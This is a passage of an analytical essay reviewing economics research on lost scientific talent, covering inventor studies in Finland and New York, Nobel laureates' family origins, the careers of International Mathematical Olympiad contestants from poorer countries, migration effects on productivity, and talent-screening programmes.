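The New York and Finnish findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. The New York finding, that early maths scores explain less than a third of the income gap, compares two income groups. The Finnish figure of 66 percent for IQ concerns differences among all men, most of which have nothing to do with their fathers' incomes. A trait can strongly influence who invents and still explain little of the gap between rich and poor, if rich and poor don't differ much in that trait.

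The ability tests also come at different ages. A school maths test at eight is too early to reflect much of what happens to a child later. Conscripts take the army test at twenty, after finishing school, so their scores may reflect both what they were born with and what has happened to them since. Finnish researchers found that the school reform had no effect on visuospatial scores, and a study of Swedish lottery winners found that extra wealth did not improve their children's cognitive skills. That makes the army test a better guide to lasting ability than a school exam, though not a pure measure of inheritance.

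Conditions also differ between the two countries. If Finland has removed some financial obstacles, ability and family culture will account for more of the remaining gap. The top and bottom fifths of Finnish families are also closer in income than their American counterparts. The American economists had no records of parents' education, so some of what they attribute to income or exposure might be due to parents' education instead.

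The disagreement was smaller at first. In a 2016 draft of the American study, Bell and colleagues wrote that differences in the skills children acquire while growing up could largely account for the income gap in invention. Similarly, the Finnish economists found almost no relationship between fathers' incomes and inventing once they accounted for the men's own education. Later versions of the American paper gave more prominence to exposure.

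### The case for inheritance

A sceptic could accept all the American data and still doubt that it shows many lost Einsteins. Inventors may inherit abilities that a maths test at age eight measures badly and interests it doesn't measure at all, such as a liking for machines or a willingness to spend years on one problem. If successful parents pass these traits on, rich and poor children with equal scores would still differ in their potential as inventors, and the part of the gap that test scores don't explain would overstate how many people are held back by circumstance.

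This objection is serious, but third-grade scores can mislead in both directions. By the age of eight, a child has already had years of good or bad homes and schools, and the 2016 draft says that the scores are not all genetic. They miss some inherited differences and include some environmental ones, so a third is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the role of inheritance. A general liking for machines also can't explain why children tend to patent in their father's exact field, or why girls are more likely to invent where more women do.

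Finnish records of boys who grew up without their biological father offer some further evidence. A boy inherits his father's genes wherever the father lives, but a highly paid father was an advantage only to sons who lived with him, and a rich stepfather brought no benefit. This suggests that a father's income matters through home life, although fathers who leave may differ in other ways, and only about 4 percent of the men grew up without theirs. The link with a father's education was not clearly weaker when he lived elsewhere. This is consistent with genetic inheritance, but Aghion and colleagues point out that an absent father can also be a role model or check on his son's schoolwork.

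None of this applies to the gap between men and women. In the larger Finnish study, men were about seven times as likely as women to become inventors, even though university was free. The army IQ scores can't show whether ability explains this gap, because there are none for women. In New York, differences between girls' and boys' test scores explained almost none of the gap between women and men in becoming inventors.

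### The families of Nobel laureates

Most inventors are not scientists of Einstein's calibre, so the family origins of outstanding scientists may be more relevant. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Novosad, Asher and colleagues, 2024) identified the father's occupation for 715 of the 739 people who won a Nobel prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2023. It used American census data to rank each occupation by its typical income and education when the laureate was born, with adjustments for poorer countries. If talent and opportunity were unrelated to family background, the average laureate's father would be at the 50th percentile.

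The average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. About two-thirds of laureates had fathers in the top tenth by income. Business owners were the most common among the fathers, but only 2.5 times as common as in the general population, whereas professors, doctors and scientists were over-represented at least a hundredfold. Knowledge at home seems to have mattered more than money, as it did in Finland, and again this could be due to exposure or genetic inheritance.

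Novosad and colleagues use these percentiles to estimate how much talent is lost. If every laureate came from the top quarter of families, spread evenly within it, their average rank would be 87.5. On that basis, they infer that over three-quarters of the children born with the greatest scientific potential never fulfilled it. The inference depends on such potential being equally common in all families.

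"Access to Opportunity in the Sciences: Evidence from the Nobel Laureates" acknowledges that genes could explain part of the pattern but doubts that they explain most of it, because nobody knows the genetics of extreme intelligence and modern science requires other skills, including managing people. A stronger argument is that the average income rank of laureates' fathers fell from the 92nd percentile to the 85th over roughly 120 years, so the pool of families approximately doubled. Genes don't change that fast, so at least some of the earlier exclusion must have been social. But the trend can't show how much of the remaining gap is social too.

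The 28 women in the sample came from even more privileged families, with fathers at the 91st income percentile on average. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they would make sense if women needed extra advantages to overcome extra obstacles. American laureates were also more likely to come from areas where poor children now tend to move up economically, which suggests that opportunity is important. But this measure of opportunity is based on people born in the 1980s, and the typical laureate was born around 1920.

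Differences between countries are larger. When Novosad and colleagues ranked fathers against everyone in the world, a tailor in the United States in 1950 was at the 97th percentile and a tailor in India was at the 46th. The average Nobel laureate's father was at the 95th, and this has barely changed since 1901. The economists say genes cannot plausibly explain the differences between countries.

Family background also matters for scientists who never win a Nobel prize. Novosad and colleagues cite work by Airoldi and Moser on leading American scientists of the 1920s, in which a privileged background predicted both who entered science and who succeeded. Stansbury and Rodriguez, measuring class by parents' education, found a substantial class gap in success among present-day academics. A scholarship that gets a poor student into research may therefore not remove the obstacles that come later.

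### How many people could a search recover?

If ability explains most of the gap, a search would recover relatively few people. The first Finnish study included about 17,600 men with IQ scores in the top 5 percent. If a search had found them all and raised each man's chance of becoming an inventor by 2.1 percentage points, the advantage a clever son gets from having a rich father, Finland would have gained about 360 inventors, or 8 percent more. That is about 15 per birth year in a country of five million people. The estimate counts some men who already had rich fathers, but it leaves out women and any benefit from having educated parents.

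If opportunity explains most of the gap, the number of people lost is much larger. The American calculation of four times as many inventors is an upper limit, but in their 2016 draft Bell and colleagues estimated that policies that realistically narrowed the gaps could increase the number of inventors by over 30 percent. For Nobel-level scientists, equal potential everywhere would mean that at least three people are lost for every laureate within countries, and about nine when the same calculation is applied to the global figures.

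A talent scout could not recover all of these people, though, because some will have lost the ability while growing up, and not everyone who kept it would become an inventor. The model implies that even among high scorers with rich fathers, only about 6 percent became inventors, so Finland has a large group of able people who stayed out of invention for reasons other than poverty. They presumably had jobs they liked better or that paid more, and getting them into research would take persuasion or higher salaries. The model can't show whether any of them could do exceptional work, because it puts everyone with a top-5-percent score, which starts at an IQ of about 125, in a single group.

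## What becomes of olympiad contestants from poorer countries?

The IMO distinguishes exceptional pupils from clever ones much better than the Finnish army's test did. Countries usually choose their teams through regional and national contests. Contestants must be under twenty and not yet at university, and they face six problems in geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, worth seven points each. Everyone gets the same problems, so economists can directly compare a contestant from Vietnam with one from Germany who got the same score.

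In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer register of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and counted papers and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database. The study includes people who gave up mathematics at nineteen, whom a study of Nobel laureates would miss. Temur, the Uzbek medallist who maintains a bank's software, would count as a contestant with no doctorate and no papers.

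About 22 percent of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, a third of those at one of the world's ten top-ranked departments. Together, the 4,710 contestants wrote more than 15,000 papers.

### What a score predicts

Olympiads differ from research in that contestants know each problem has a solution and have very little time to find it, without books or colleagues. Even so, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, and points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. The Fields medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and former IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 awarded between 1994 and 2018. Agarwal and Gaule calculated that an IMO gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win one as a graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme.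 That ratio is based on only about five winners, so the true figure could be well above or below fifty, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A high score might also help a career by bringing opportunities. In a fuller 2018 version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just reached the score for a medal with those who just missed it. The two groups were about equally likely to take a doctorate and published about as much, so the medal itself seems to change little. The score is still only a rough guide to any one person's future, since it explained only about 8 percent of the variation in doctorates, papers and citations.

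### The gap at equal scores

The main analysis compares contestants who earned the same score in the same year, grouped by their country's income in the World Bank's classification for 2000. About half of the contestants came from high-income countries and 11 percent from low-income ones. The table shows how far each poorer group fell short of contestants from high-income countries. The last two columns convert the published coefficients into percentages.

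| Contestant's country | Mathematics doctorate (percentage points) | Papers (coefficient) | Papers (percent) | Citations (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle income | −4.0 | −0.083 | −8 | −16 |
| Lower-middle income | −10.1 | −0.194 | −18 | −27 |
| Low income | −15.2 | −0.337 | −29 | −43 |

Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were 15.2 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same scores (their text gives the gap as 16). About 26 percent of contestants from rich countries took one, so at equal scores the rate for the poorest group was about 11 percent. A contestant from a low-income country would need to score about 14 more points to have the same chance as one from a rich country.

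The paper's best-known figures, 34 percent fewer papers and 56 percent fewer citations, are too high. Agarwal and Gaule read the coefficients −0.337 and −0.560 directly as percentages, which is accurate only for coefficients close to zero. The outcome they analysed was the natural logarithm of the number of papers plus one, and a coefficient *c* on a logarithm corresponds to a proportional change of *e*^*c* − 1. This formula gives a fall of 29 percent for papers and 43 percent for citations.

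Even the corrected percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. Economists add one to the number of papers before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. This matters here because 78 percent of the contestants had no mathematics doctorate, so presumably a great many had no papers. On this scale, going from no papers to one counts for slightly more than going from 10 to 20. The result therefore combines whether someone publishes at all with how much they publish, and the weight given to each depends on the number added. Adding a half would have given a different percentage. The gap in doctorates is the most reliable number in the study, because a contestant either has a doctorate or doesn't, which avoids this problem.

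Most of the loss occurs at the doctorate stage. If contestants without a doctorate published nothing, the lower rate of doctorates in the poorest group would account for about nine-tenths of the gap in papers between the poorest and richest groups. Among contestants who finished a doctorate, those from low-income countries still published less, but the difference could be due to chance, and those from middle-income countries published about as much as anyone else.

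The 2018 version also estimates how the gap varies with ability. A contestant with 10 points had about a 19 percent chance of earning a doctorate if he came from a rich country and 7 percent if he came from a poor one. With 35 points, the chances were about 49 and 29 percent. The strongest contestants from poor countries were therefore much more likely than the weaker ones to become mathematicians, but their shortfall relative to contestants from rich countries with the same score was also larger, at about 20 doctorates per hundred contestants compared with 12.

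*The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described signs that the disadvantage was shrinking as encouraging. For low-income countries as a whole, it shrank from 24 points among contestants of the 1980s to 13 points among those of the 1990s, but it did not shrink among gold medallists. The post also described upper-middle-income countries as doing as well as rich ones, which fits the 1980s better than the 1990s, when their contestants fell about 7 points behind. More countries were joining the IMO throughout this period, so some of these changes may reflect who was competing.

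### How much mathematics is missing?

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that contestants' output would be 10 percent higher if those from poorer countries published at the rate of those from rich ones. They multiplied each group's share of contestants by its coefficient for papers:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 = 0.097

The same calculation for citations gives 17 percent. Agarwal and Gaule describe this as the effect of bringing contestants from low-income countries up to the rich-country rate, but the calculation also raises both middle-income groups. Low-income countries alone contribute less than 4 of the 10 percentage points. The calculation also treats a change in the average logarithm as a change in total output. The two can differ a lot when one contestant has 264 papers and the average is 3.3.

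The 10 percent applies only to work by IMO contestants. Ten percent of their 15,000 papers is 1,500, which is a small addition to mathematics from twenty years of contests and careers lasting up to three decades. Of the 89,068 people in the Genealogy Project who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010, 665 were IMO medallists, fewer than one in a hundred.

The number of missing people may be more useful than the number of missing papers. Applying the same method to doctorates gives about 220 missing mathematicians over the twenty years, or 11 a year. Nobody would notice the loss of 11 ordinary mathematicians a year, but medallists are so over-represented among winners of the highest prizes that even this small group might occasionally include someone who would have changed the field.

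### Reasons for leaving mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why contestants from poorer countries drop out, and some of the possible reasons would weaken the case for helping them. These contestants may enter competitions mainly to win a university place and be less interested in mathematics for its own sake. They may have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would indicate less ability. They may choose better-paid work because their families need the money, or because they prefer it.

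Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from rich ones to have competed in an earlier IMO. This is some evidence against their having trained harder, since someone who competes twice has usually been through more training camps. But earlier participation is a crude measure of training, because a pupil may train for three years before a single attempt. Contestants from low-income countries also scored about 3 points higher on average than those from rich ones, which could result from harder training or from tougher selection at home.

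Contestants from low-income countries were about as likely as those from rich ones to take a doctorate abroad, but nearly 15 percentage points less likely to take one in their own country, which accounts for the whole gap in doctorates. When Agarwal and Gaule accounted for how much mathematics each country publishes, the gap fell from 15.2 to 11.2 points. Weak research at home may therefore explain about a quarter of it, although countries that publish little mathematics are likely to differ in other ways too. This explanation would fit the case of Temur, who may be unable to leave Uzbekistan for six years because his father is sick. A good doctoral programme in Tashkent would then help him more than a place at Princeton.

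Agarwal and Gaule searched the web for the current jobs of the 2,272 contestants who won medals. Medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to work in university mathematics, and no more likely to work in other academic subjects. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to have no online profile, and these medallists are the "invisible geniuses" of the paper's title. In an earlier passage that appears in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, the same economists mention that contestants from developing countries took slightly more doctorates in other subjects, but far too few to make up for the gap in mathematics.

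The data don't show that the talent of those who disappear is wasted, although Marginal Revolution concluded that it is. The economists found no profile for 46 percent of all medallists, including many from rich countries. An engineer in Hanoi may have no use for LinkedIn, and a name with several spellings in the Latin alphabet is harder to find. Agarwal and Gaule accept that some of these people may do valuable work. They still think the world is probably making poor use of their talent, because they believe olympiad contestants are much better at mathematics than at anything else.

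The careers of Nigeria's contestants suggest that people who leave mathematics can still succeed elsewhere. The news site Condia traced alumni of the country's teams and found that almost all of those from 2006 to 2021 were in science or technology. One worked on the flow of oil and gas for TotalEnergies and another on making semiconductors for Applied Materials. A study that counted mathematics papers would treat both as losses. A funder who wanted them in research would have to offer them something better than their current careers.

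### Pupils who never compete

Everyone in this study had already come through their country's schools, been noticed, and reached an international contest. Agarwal and Gaule therefore consider their estimates a lower bound on the effect of being born in a poor country. Marginal Revolution goes further and claims that most potentially great mathematicians from poor countries are lost long before any olympiad.

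That is plausible, but the IMO is poor evidence for it. Agarwal and Gaule point out that high-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but 48 percent of IMO contestants and 64 percent of gold medallists. Taken at face value, the first two figures mean that a person in a rich country is about five times as likely to become a contestant as a person elsewhere.

Much of that difference may come from the limit of six contestants per country. If the world had ten rich countries with 10 million people each and one poor country with 900 million, and talent and schooling were the same everywhere, the rich countries would send 60 contestants and the poor one six. The rich countries would have 10 percent of the population but 91 percent of the contestants, even though no talent was wasted. Similarly, many real rich countries are small, while China and India have over a billion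 people each and can send no more contestants than Iceland.

The limit of six contestants per country also affects medals, since the seventh-best pupil in China cannot win gold however good she is. But the selectors who left her out know who she is. A large country may therefore have many brilliant teenagers who never appear in IMO records but whom a scholarship programme could find by asking the selectors.

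The figure for gold medallists also looks too high for the years the study covers. Of the roughly 380 people with gold medals in the 2018 version, 54 came from China, 43 from the Soviet Union or Russia, and 26 from Romania. Bulgaria, Hungary, Iran and Vietnam had more than ten each. None of these was a high-income country in 2000, and together they account for at least 167 of the medallists, so less than 60 percent came from high-income countries.

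Other facts are stronger signs of undiscovered talent. Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo each had more than 20 million people but had never taken part when Agarwal and Gaule wrote. Some of their teenagers could very probably have competed. Only 10 percent of contestants in 2018 were women, and the team limit can't explain that. National results also change slowly. *From Medals to Momentum*, a Global Talent Fund working paper by Lee, found that 90 percent of countries in the top third of the rankings were still there twenty years later. Talent is unlikely to be so unevenly spread for so long, so the rankings presumably depend a good deal on population and established training systems. To estimate how much talent poor countries lose, researchers would need to compare countries of similar size or test whole populations of schoolchildren.

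### Where contestants want to study

If weak universities at home are part of the problem, contestants could go abroad, as many great scientists have. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) found that immigrants to the United States made up 21 percent of Nobel laureates in the natural sciences since 2000 and 33 percent of Fields medallists since 1990. But only one of all the Nobel laureates in the data was born in a low-income or lower-middle-income country.

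To learn why more contestants don't move, the economists surveyed them in June 2019 through the leaders of national IMO teams. They received 610 usable responses from 76 countries, mostly from people who had competed in the previous decade. They asked, among other things, where contestants had studied for their first degree and where they would have studied if they could have gone anywhere. Contestants from developing countries answered as follows.

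| Place of first degree | Actually studied there | Wanted to study there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 15% |
| Other foreign country | 18% | 8% |
| Own country | 51% | 11% |

The gap between 66 and 25 percent includes everyone who didn't get what they wanted, including some who applied to Harvard and were turned down. Several other answers suggest that money was a major reason. Among respondents who had not applied to leading American universities, 57 percent of those from developing countries said tuition or living costs were a very important reason, compared with 37 percent of those from richer countries. Respondents also chose between hypothetical offers, such as an unfunded place at Stanford and a funded one at Boston University. Those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to choose the funded offer.

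The survey mainly covers a decade with 5,666 contestants, and only about one in nine of them responded. Those interested in studying abroad may have been more likely to reply. Contestants from South Asia made up 4 percent of the total but 1 percent of respondents, or about six people. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, where a large share of the world's poor children live.

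Only 11 to 15 percent of respondents named the immigration climate as a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scholarships would attract more talent than a promise of permanent residence after graduation, because most contestants from poor countries already want to go but cannot pay. But the survey predates the pandemic and the later tightening of student and work visa rules in the United States and the United Kingdom. The number of American student visas fell by 70 percent between the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. In September 2020 the US government also proposed to stop letting foreign students stay for as long as their studies last. Students who ranked visas low among their worries in 2019 might well rank them higher now, and scholarships would not help those who can't enter the country.

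The economists also estimated from the survey that if the United States closed its borders to these students, the share studying in their own country would rise to 71 percent, about 40 percent above its level at the time. Most of those who had gone to America had no offer from any other foreign country.

### Does moving make people more productive?

Agarwal and colleagues compared medallists who competed between 1981 and 2000 by where they lived in 2016, accounting for home country, year and IMO score. Medallists who had moved to the United States had produced about 5.2 times as many mathematics papers, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home. The ratio was about 2.8 for those in Britain and 3.2 for those in other foreign countries. Only 0.8 percent of those who stayed at home had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians. The rate was 5.2 percentage points higher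 for those who moved to the United States, but migrants to other countries were not clearly more likely to speak there than those who stayed.

Some of this difference surely reflects who migrates. American universities select the foreign mathematicians they take, and they can see much more about an applicant than an olympiad score. Since scores explain only about 8 percent of the variation in output, two medallists with equal scores can differ greatly in drive, originality and interest in research. The one with more of these qualities is more likely to win a place at MIT, and would probably have published more even if both had stayed in Bucharest.

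Another problem is how the economists recorded migration. They noted where medallists lived in 2016, when many careers were well advanced, so someone who went to America, struggled and returned home counted as having stayed. They also found current jobs for only 55 percent of medallists and assumed that everyone else was still in their home country. Academics are easier to find online than, say, a programmer in Texas with no public profile, so some migrants who published nothing were counted as stayers and lowered the stayers' average.

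The assumption that untraced medallists stayed at home could greatly affect the result. If the medallists whom the economists couldn't trace had no papers, then the stayers they did trace published at least 1.8 times as much as the average for everyone counted as a stayer. Comparing only people whose location is known would then reduce the American advantage from fivefold to less than threefold. That would overcorrect, because many of the untraced people really did stay at home and leave mathematics.

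The journal version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), attributes most of the advantage to academics being more productive in the United States than at home, and less of it to migrants being more likely to become academics. A 2021 summary published by the IMF, where Agarwal then worked, attributed about half to each. The newer result is somewhat reassuring, because academics are the people a web search is least likely to miss. But selection is still a problem, since American departments try to hire the academics who publish most.

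There are good reasons to think that moving helps. A student at a leading department has better supervisors and cleverer classmates, and probably hears about new ideas sooner. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie suggesting that foreign doctoral students publish more if they work in the United States. They also cite a study of Indian software workers by Michael Clemens, which used the random processing of American visas to show that location affects earnings. The visa study is much stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it measures programmers' earnings rather than research output. No study has randomly assigned scholarships to olympiad medallists and compared their later research.

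### The estimated gain of 42 percent

In their 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the scientific output of future contestants would rise by 42 percent if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so. The calculation starts with the survey. About 67 percent of respondents from all countries stayed at home, 15 percent went to the United States and 19 percent went elsewhere. If all of them got their wish to study in America, those shares would become 48, 41 and 11 percent. The economists set the output of a stayer at 1, of a migrant to the United States at 4.2 and of a migrant to another country at 2.2. Multiplying each group's share by its output gives these totals for stayers, migrants to the United States and other migrants, in that order:

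Now: 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.42 = 1.72

If everyone got their wish: 0.48 + 1.72 + 0.24 = 2.44

The second total is 42 percent larger than the first.

This calculation uses 4.2 where it should use 5.2. Their regression implies that migrants to America produce 5.2 times as much as stayers, which is 4.2 times more. The figure for other countries should likewise be 3.2. With both corrections the gain is 44 percent, so the mistake makes little difference. The 2023 abstract puts the gain at "up to 50 %".

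The assumptions matter more. The estimated gain attributes the whole difference between migrants and stayers to migration. If migration caused only half of that difference, the gain would fall to about 22 percent. The calculation also combines two kinds of move. The survey data show where people took their first degree, while the productivity figures describe where older medallists were living, on average, more than two decades after they competed. Someone who studies at Princeton and then goes home might get only part of the benefit.

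The economists present the 42 percent gain as the result of removing financial barriers, but their estimate assumes that every student who wants an American place gets one, including those whom the universities would reject. It also includes contestants from rich countries, 21 percent of whom wanted to study in the United States while 6 percent did so. Part of the gain would therefore come from students from countries such as Germany and Canada moving to American universities, which has little to do with lost Einsteins. A programme that funded only contestants from poor countries would achieve less. As with Agarwal and Gaule's 10 percent, its gain would apply only to the output of IMO contestants.

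Another option is to build good universities closer to where contestants live. Agarwal and colleagues mention IMPA, a public mathematics institute in Brazil that attracts talented students from across South America, and New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, which some respondents named as their first choice. Good institutions in poorer regions would suit people who can't or won't emigrate, and Agarwal and Gaule's data suggest that the missing doctorates are mainly ones that contestants would have taken at home. But building a university department costs far more than paying one student's fees and takes much longer.

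### Who loses a place?

Both estimates also assume that newcomers don't take anyone else's place. Universities admit a limited number of doctoral students and hire a limited number of professors, so a gifted Vietnamese student who gets a place may keep out an American. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many accomplished Russian mathematicians moved to the United States, and the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that they displaced American mathematicians.

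Agarwal and Gaule reply that knowledge advances most when the most talented people have the positions, even if some mathematicians lose out. They found that IMO medallists published roughly three times as much as others who earned doctorates from the same department in the same year, which supports this view. The person who misses out will usually be one of the weaker candidates, so mathematics could gain even if every newcomer replaced someone. Newcomers may also make their colleagues more productive by sharing ideas.

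But displacement does reduce the gain, because the work the displaced person would have done has to be subtracted from the newcomer's. The size of the reduction depends partly on how a donor spends the money. A scholarship at a university with a fixed intake mainly changes who gets in. Paying for an additional doctoral place avoids displacing another applicant, at least until the new graduates start looking for jobs.

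## Can missing talent be found and developed?

Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal, was more interested in literature than maths at her middle school in Tehran, according to *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026). After a bad maths test, she reportedly tore up the paper and said she would never study the subject again. Iran then launched olympiad training camps and a summer workshop for gifted pupils. Within a few years, Mirzakhani had won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the second with a perfect score, and she later earned a doctorate at Harvard.

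A programme to produce more careers like Mirzakhani's would have to find able children, train them, and change what they go on to do. It could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A contest can identify future scientists without improving their abilities, and pupils who benefit from a course may still go into banking rather than research. Her case can't show how much the training mattered, because nobody knows what she would have done without it.

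Much of the recent evidence comes from the economists Agarwal and Gaule and their co-authors. Agarwal and Gaule also co-founded the Global Talent Fund, which publishes their working papers and runs programmes based on the findings. According to an essay published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the Fund trained hundreds of students and maths coaches across 50 countries under its earlier name, the Global Talent Network.

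### What a medal predicts

Physics, chemistry, biology and informatics (mainly programming) have international olympiads too. Together with the IMO, they produce about 1,000 medallists a year. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that these medallists go on to win 10 percent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Three in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize, 60 times the rate among MIT alumni.

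An earlier draft, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), explains the method. The economists listed 2,125 people who won at least one of 126 awards, including the Nobel prizes and the Fields Medal, between 2010 and 2023. They looked for these names among 37,244 people who had taken part in the five olympiads since 1959. They also recorded where each prizewinner earned an undergraduate degree, to compare medallists with graduates of ten leading universities.

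The draft's figures are lower than those of 2025. In the draft, Olympiad participants won 5 percent of the prizes, and 1 in 56 IMO gold medallists won one, about 40 times the MIT rate. The results presumably depend on which prizes count as major, and they are based on very few people. The contests of 1981 to 2000 produced about 380 gold medallists, so a rate of 1 in 56 would mean about seven prizewinners, and 3 in 100 would mean about eleven.

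The comparison is also a little unfair to MIT, because the gold medallists are about 50 people a year who have already shown that they are outstanding at mathematics, whereas MIT's alumni include many who never intended to do research. Comparing the medallists with MIT's best mathematicians at the same age would be more informative. The medal would still be a useful signal unless that comparison shrank the ratio enormously.

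Most of that signal comes from mathematics. IMO participants won 82 percent of the prizes that went to olympiad participants. Eleven of their prizes were outside mathematics, more than former physics or informatics contestants won in all fields. Chemistry contestants won one prize and biology contestants none. Timing may explain some of this, since the biology olympiad began in 1990 and its first contestants were only about fifty years old in 2023. The Fields Medal, by contrast, goes to mathematicians aged 40 or under. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics contests may also attract more pupils, because they require only pen and paper, or may test something closer to scientific ability.

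Prizes are rare, so the economists also checked how many of the 100 best scorers in each olympiad held in 2000 had earned a doctorate. Overall, 58 percent had, including 64 percent of those from rich countries and 53 percent of those from low and lower-middle-income countries. This gap fits the shortfall already seen among IMO contestants from poor countries. Still, a top scorer from a poor country is likely to enter research, whereas only 0.08 percent of Indians, for comparison, earn a doctorate.

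### Most top scientists were never medallists

If medallists win 10 percent of the top prizes, the other 90 percent go to people without medals, some of whom were too old for the olympiads or came from countries without a team. But a review in *Science*, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), gives a more general reason to doubt that a search among teenagers would find most of the best future scientists. It combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the top internationally in fields such as science, music, chess and sport. Where the best young performers could be compared with the best adults, the two groups were usually "nearly 90% different".

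That percentage is easy to misread. To calculate it, Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people who were in both groups by the number who were in at least one. In sport, 18 percent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as seniors, and 28 percent of senior internationals had been junior internationals. The overlap is therefore:

1 ÷ (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) = 0.12

About 88 percent of these athletes were in only one group. Nearly one in five of the promising juniors succeeded, so their failure rate was lower than 88 percent.

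The overlap is also bound to be small when one group is much bigger than the other. The review's largest difference, 99 percent, is between the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties. Even if all those children had become top earners, they would have made up only a fifth of that group, and the difference would still have been 80 percent.

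Olympiad medallists can be far more likely than other people to become leading scientists and still make up a small minority of them, because so few people win medals. Suppose 1,000 out of a million teenagers win medals, and 1 in 50 medallists becomes a leading scientist, compared with 1 in 5,000 of the others. That would give 20 leading scientists who won medals and about 200 who didn't, so about ten in eleven leading scientists would never have won a medal, even though medallists were 100 times more likely to become one.

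Güllich and colleagues make the same point with athletes. Those who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones. But more than 99 percent of young athletes never reach the junior championships, and over 70 percent of senior internationals come from this group. In the imaginary example, a funder with 100 scholarships could expect to find two future leading scientists if it chose medallists, and would almost certainly find none if it chose teenagers at random. But if it considered only medallists, it could reach at most a small fraction of future leading scientists.

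The review also makes the stronger and more doubtful claim that, among the very best adults, early success is associated with slightly worse results later. Future Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely than winners of the country's highest national science award to have held a scholarship as students. Adult chess players ranked in the world's top three had been weaker at 14 than those ranked fourth to tenth, although this comparison involves only 24 players. Güllich and colleagues conclude that programmes should look for young people who are above average and work seriously at several subjects, rather than select people for top early performance.

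Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's reply that such a pattern can appear among the elite even if early success helps in the population as a whole. Suppose scientists are nominated for a Nobel for a strong early record, a great later discovery, or a mixture of the two, and the prize then goes to the greatest discovery. Nominees with weak early records must have made a great discovery to be nominated. They will therefore win more often than nominees with strong early records, even if a strong early record does nothing to prevent a great discovery.

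Güllich and colleagues discuss two other possible statistical artefacts, the narrow range of ability among elite performers and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that uses simulations and records from chess and athletics, supports Nivard by showing that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors among world-class adults. This criticism doesn't change the counts of who was in which group, so it is still true that most top adults were not top juniors, but it does undermine the advice to pass over the best young performers.

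### Children who never enter a contest

Nasrin, the girl on the river island in Bangladesh, has no olympiad score. A contest that never gave a medal to a mediocre pupil could still miss nearly all the brilliant ones, and its results would look just as impressive. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 draft that many gifted pupils never hear of a contest, can't afford the fee or dislike competing.

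Comparing countries after allowing for their population and income can show where contests may be missing talent. *Medal Factories* (Agarwal, Gaule and Lee, 2025) found that these two factors explain about half of the variation in countries' results in both science olympiads and Olympic sports. Several countries did consistently worse than predicted, particularly in Africa and the Middle East. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population but has won only three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

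This is better evidence than a raw medal count, but a shortage of medals does not directly measure undiscovered talent. Bad schools may have prevented the ability from developing. Countries that do well in the science olympiads also tend to do well in the Summer Olympics, so some of the difference may come from how seriously a country prepares people for international competition rather than from how many able teenagers it has.

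National olympiad results can improve. In the working paper that found stable rankings at the top, Lee also found that 40 percent of countries in the bottom third, including the Philippines and Tunisia, rose to the middle third. In countries that improved, later contestants were more likely to study abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. It is unclear whether better olympiad results led to these opportunities or growing prosperity produced both.

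A more direct solution is universal screening, in which schools test every pupil instead of waiting for parents or teachers to nominate them. Brazil comes close with its national mathematics olympiad for public schools, which about 18 million pupils, or 90 percent of the school-age population, take part in. A contest on that scale could reach a child like Nasrin even if her family didn't know it existed.

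Like New York's school tests, an exam for every pupil can't separate the extraordinary from the excellent, so contests add harder rounds. In the United States, pupils who score in the top percentiles of an open competition take an invitational exam, and the best 500 of those pupils enter the national olympiad. Further tests and training camps narrow the group to a team of six.

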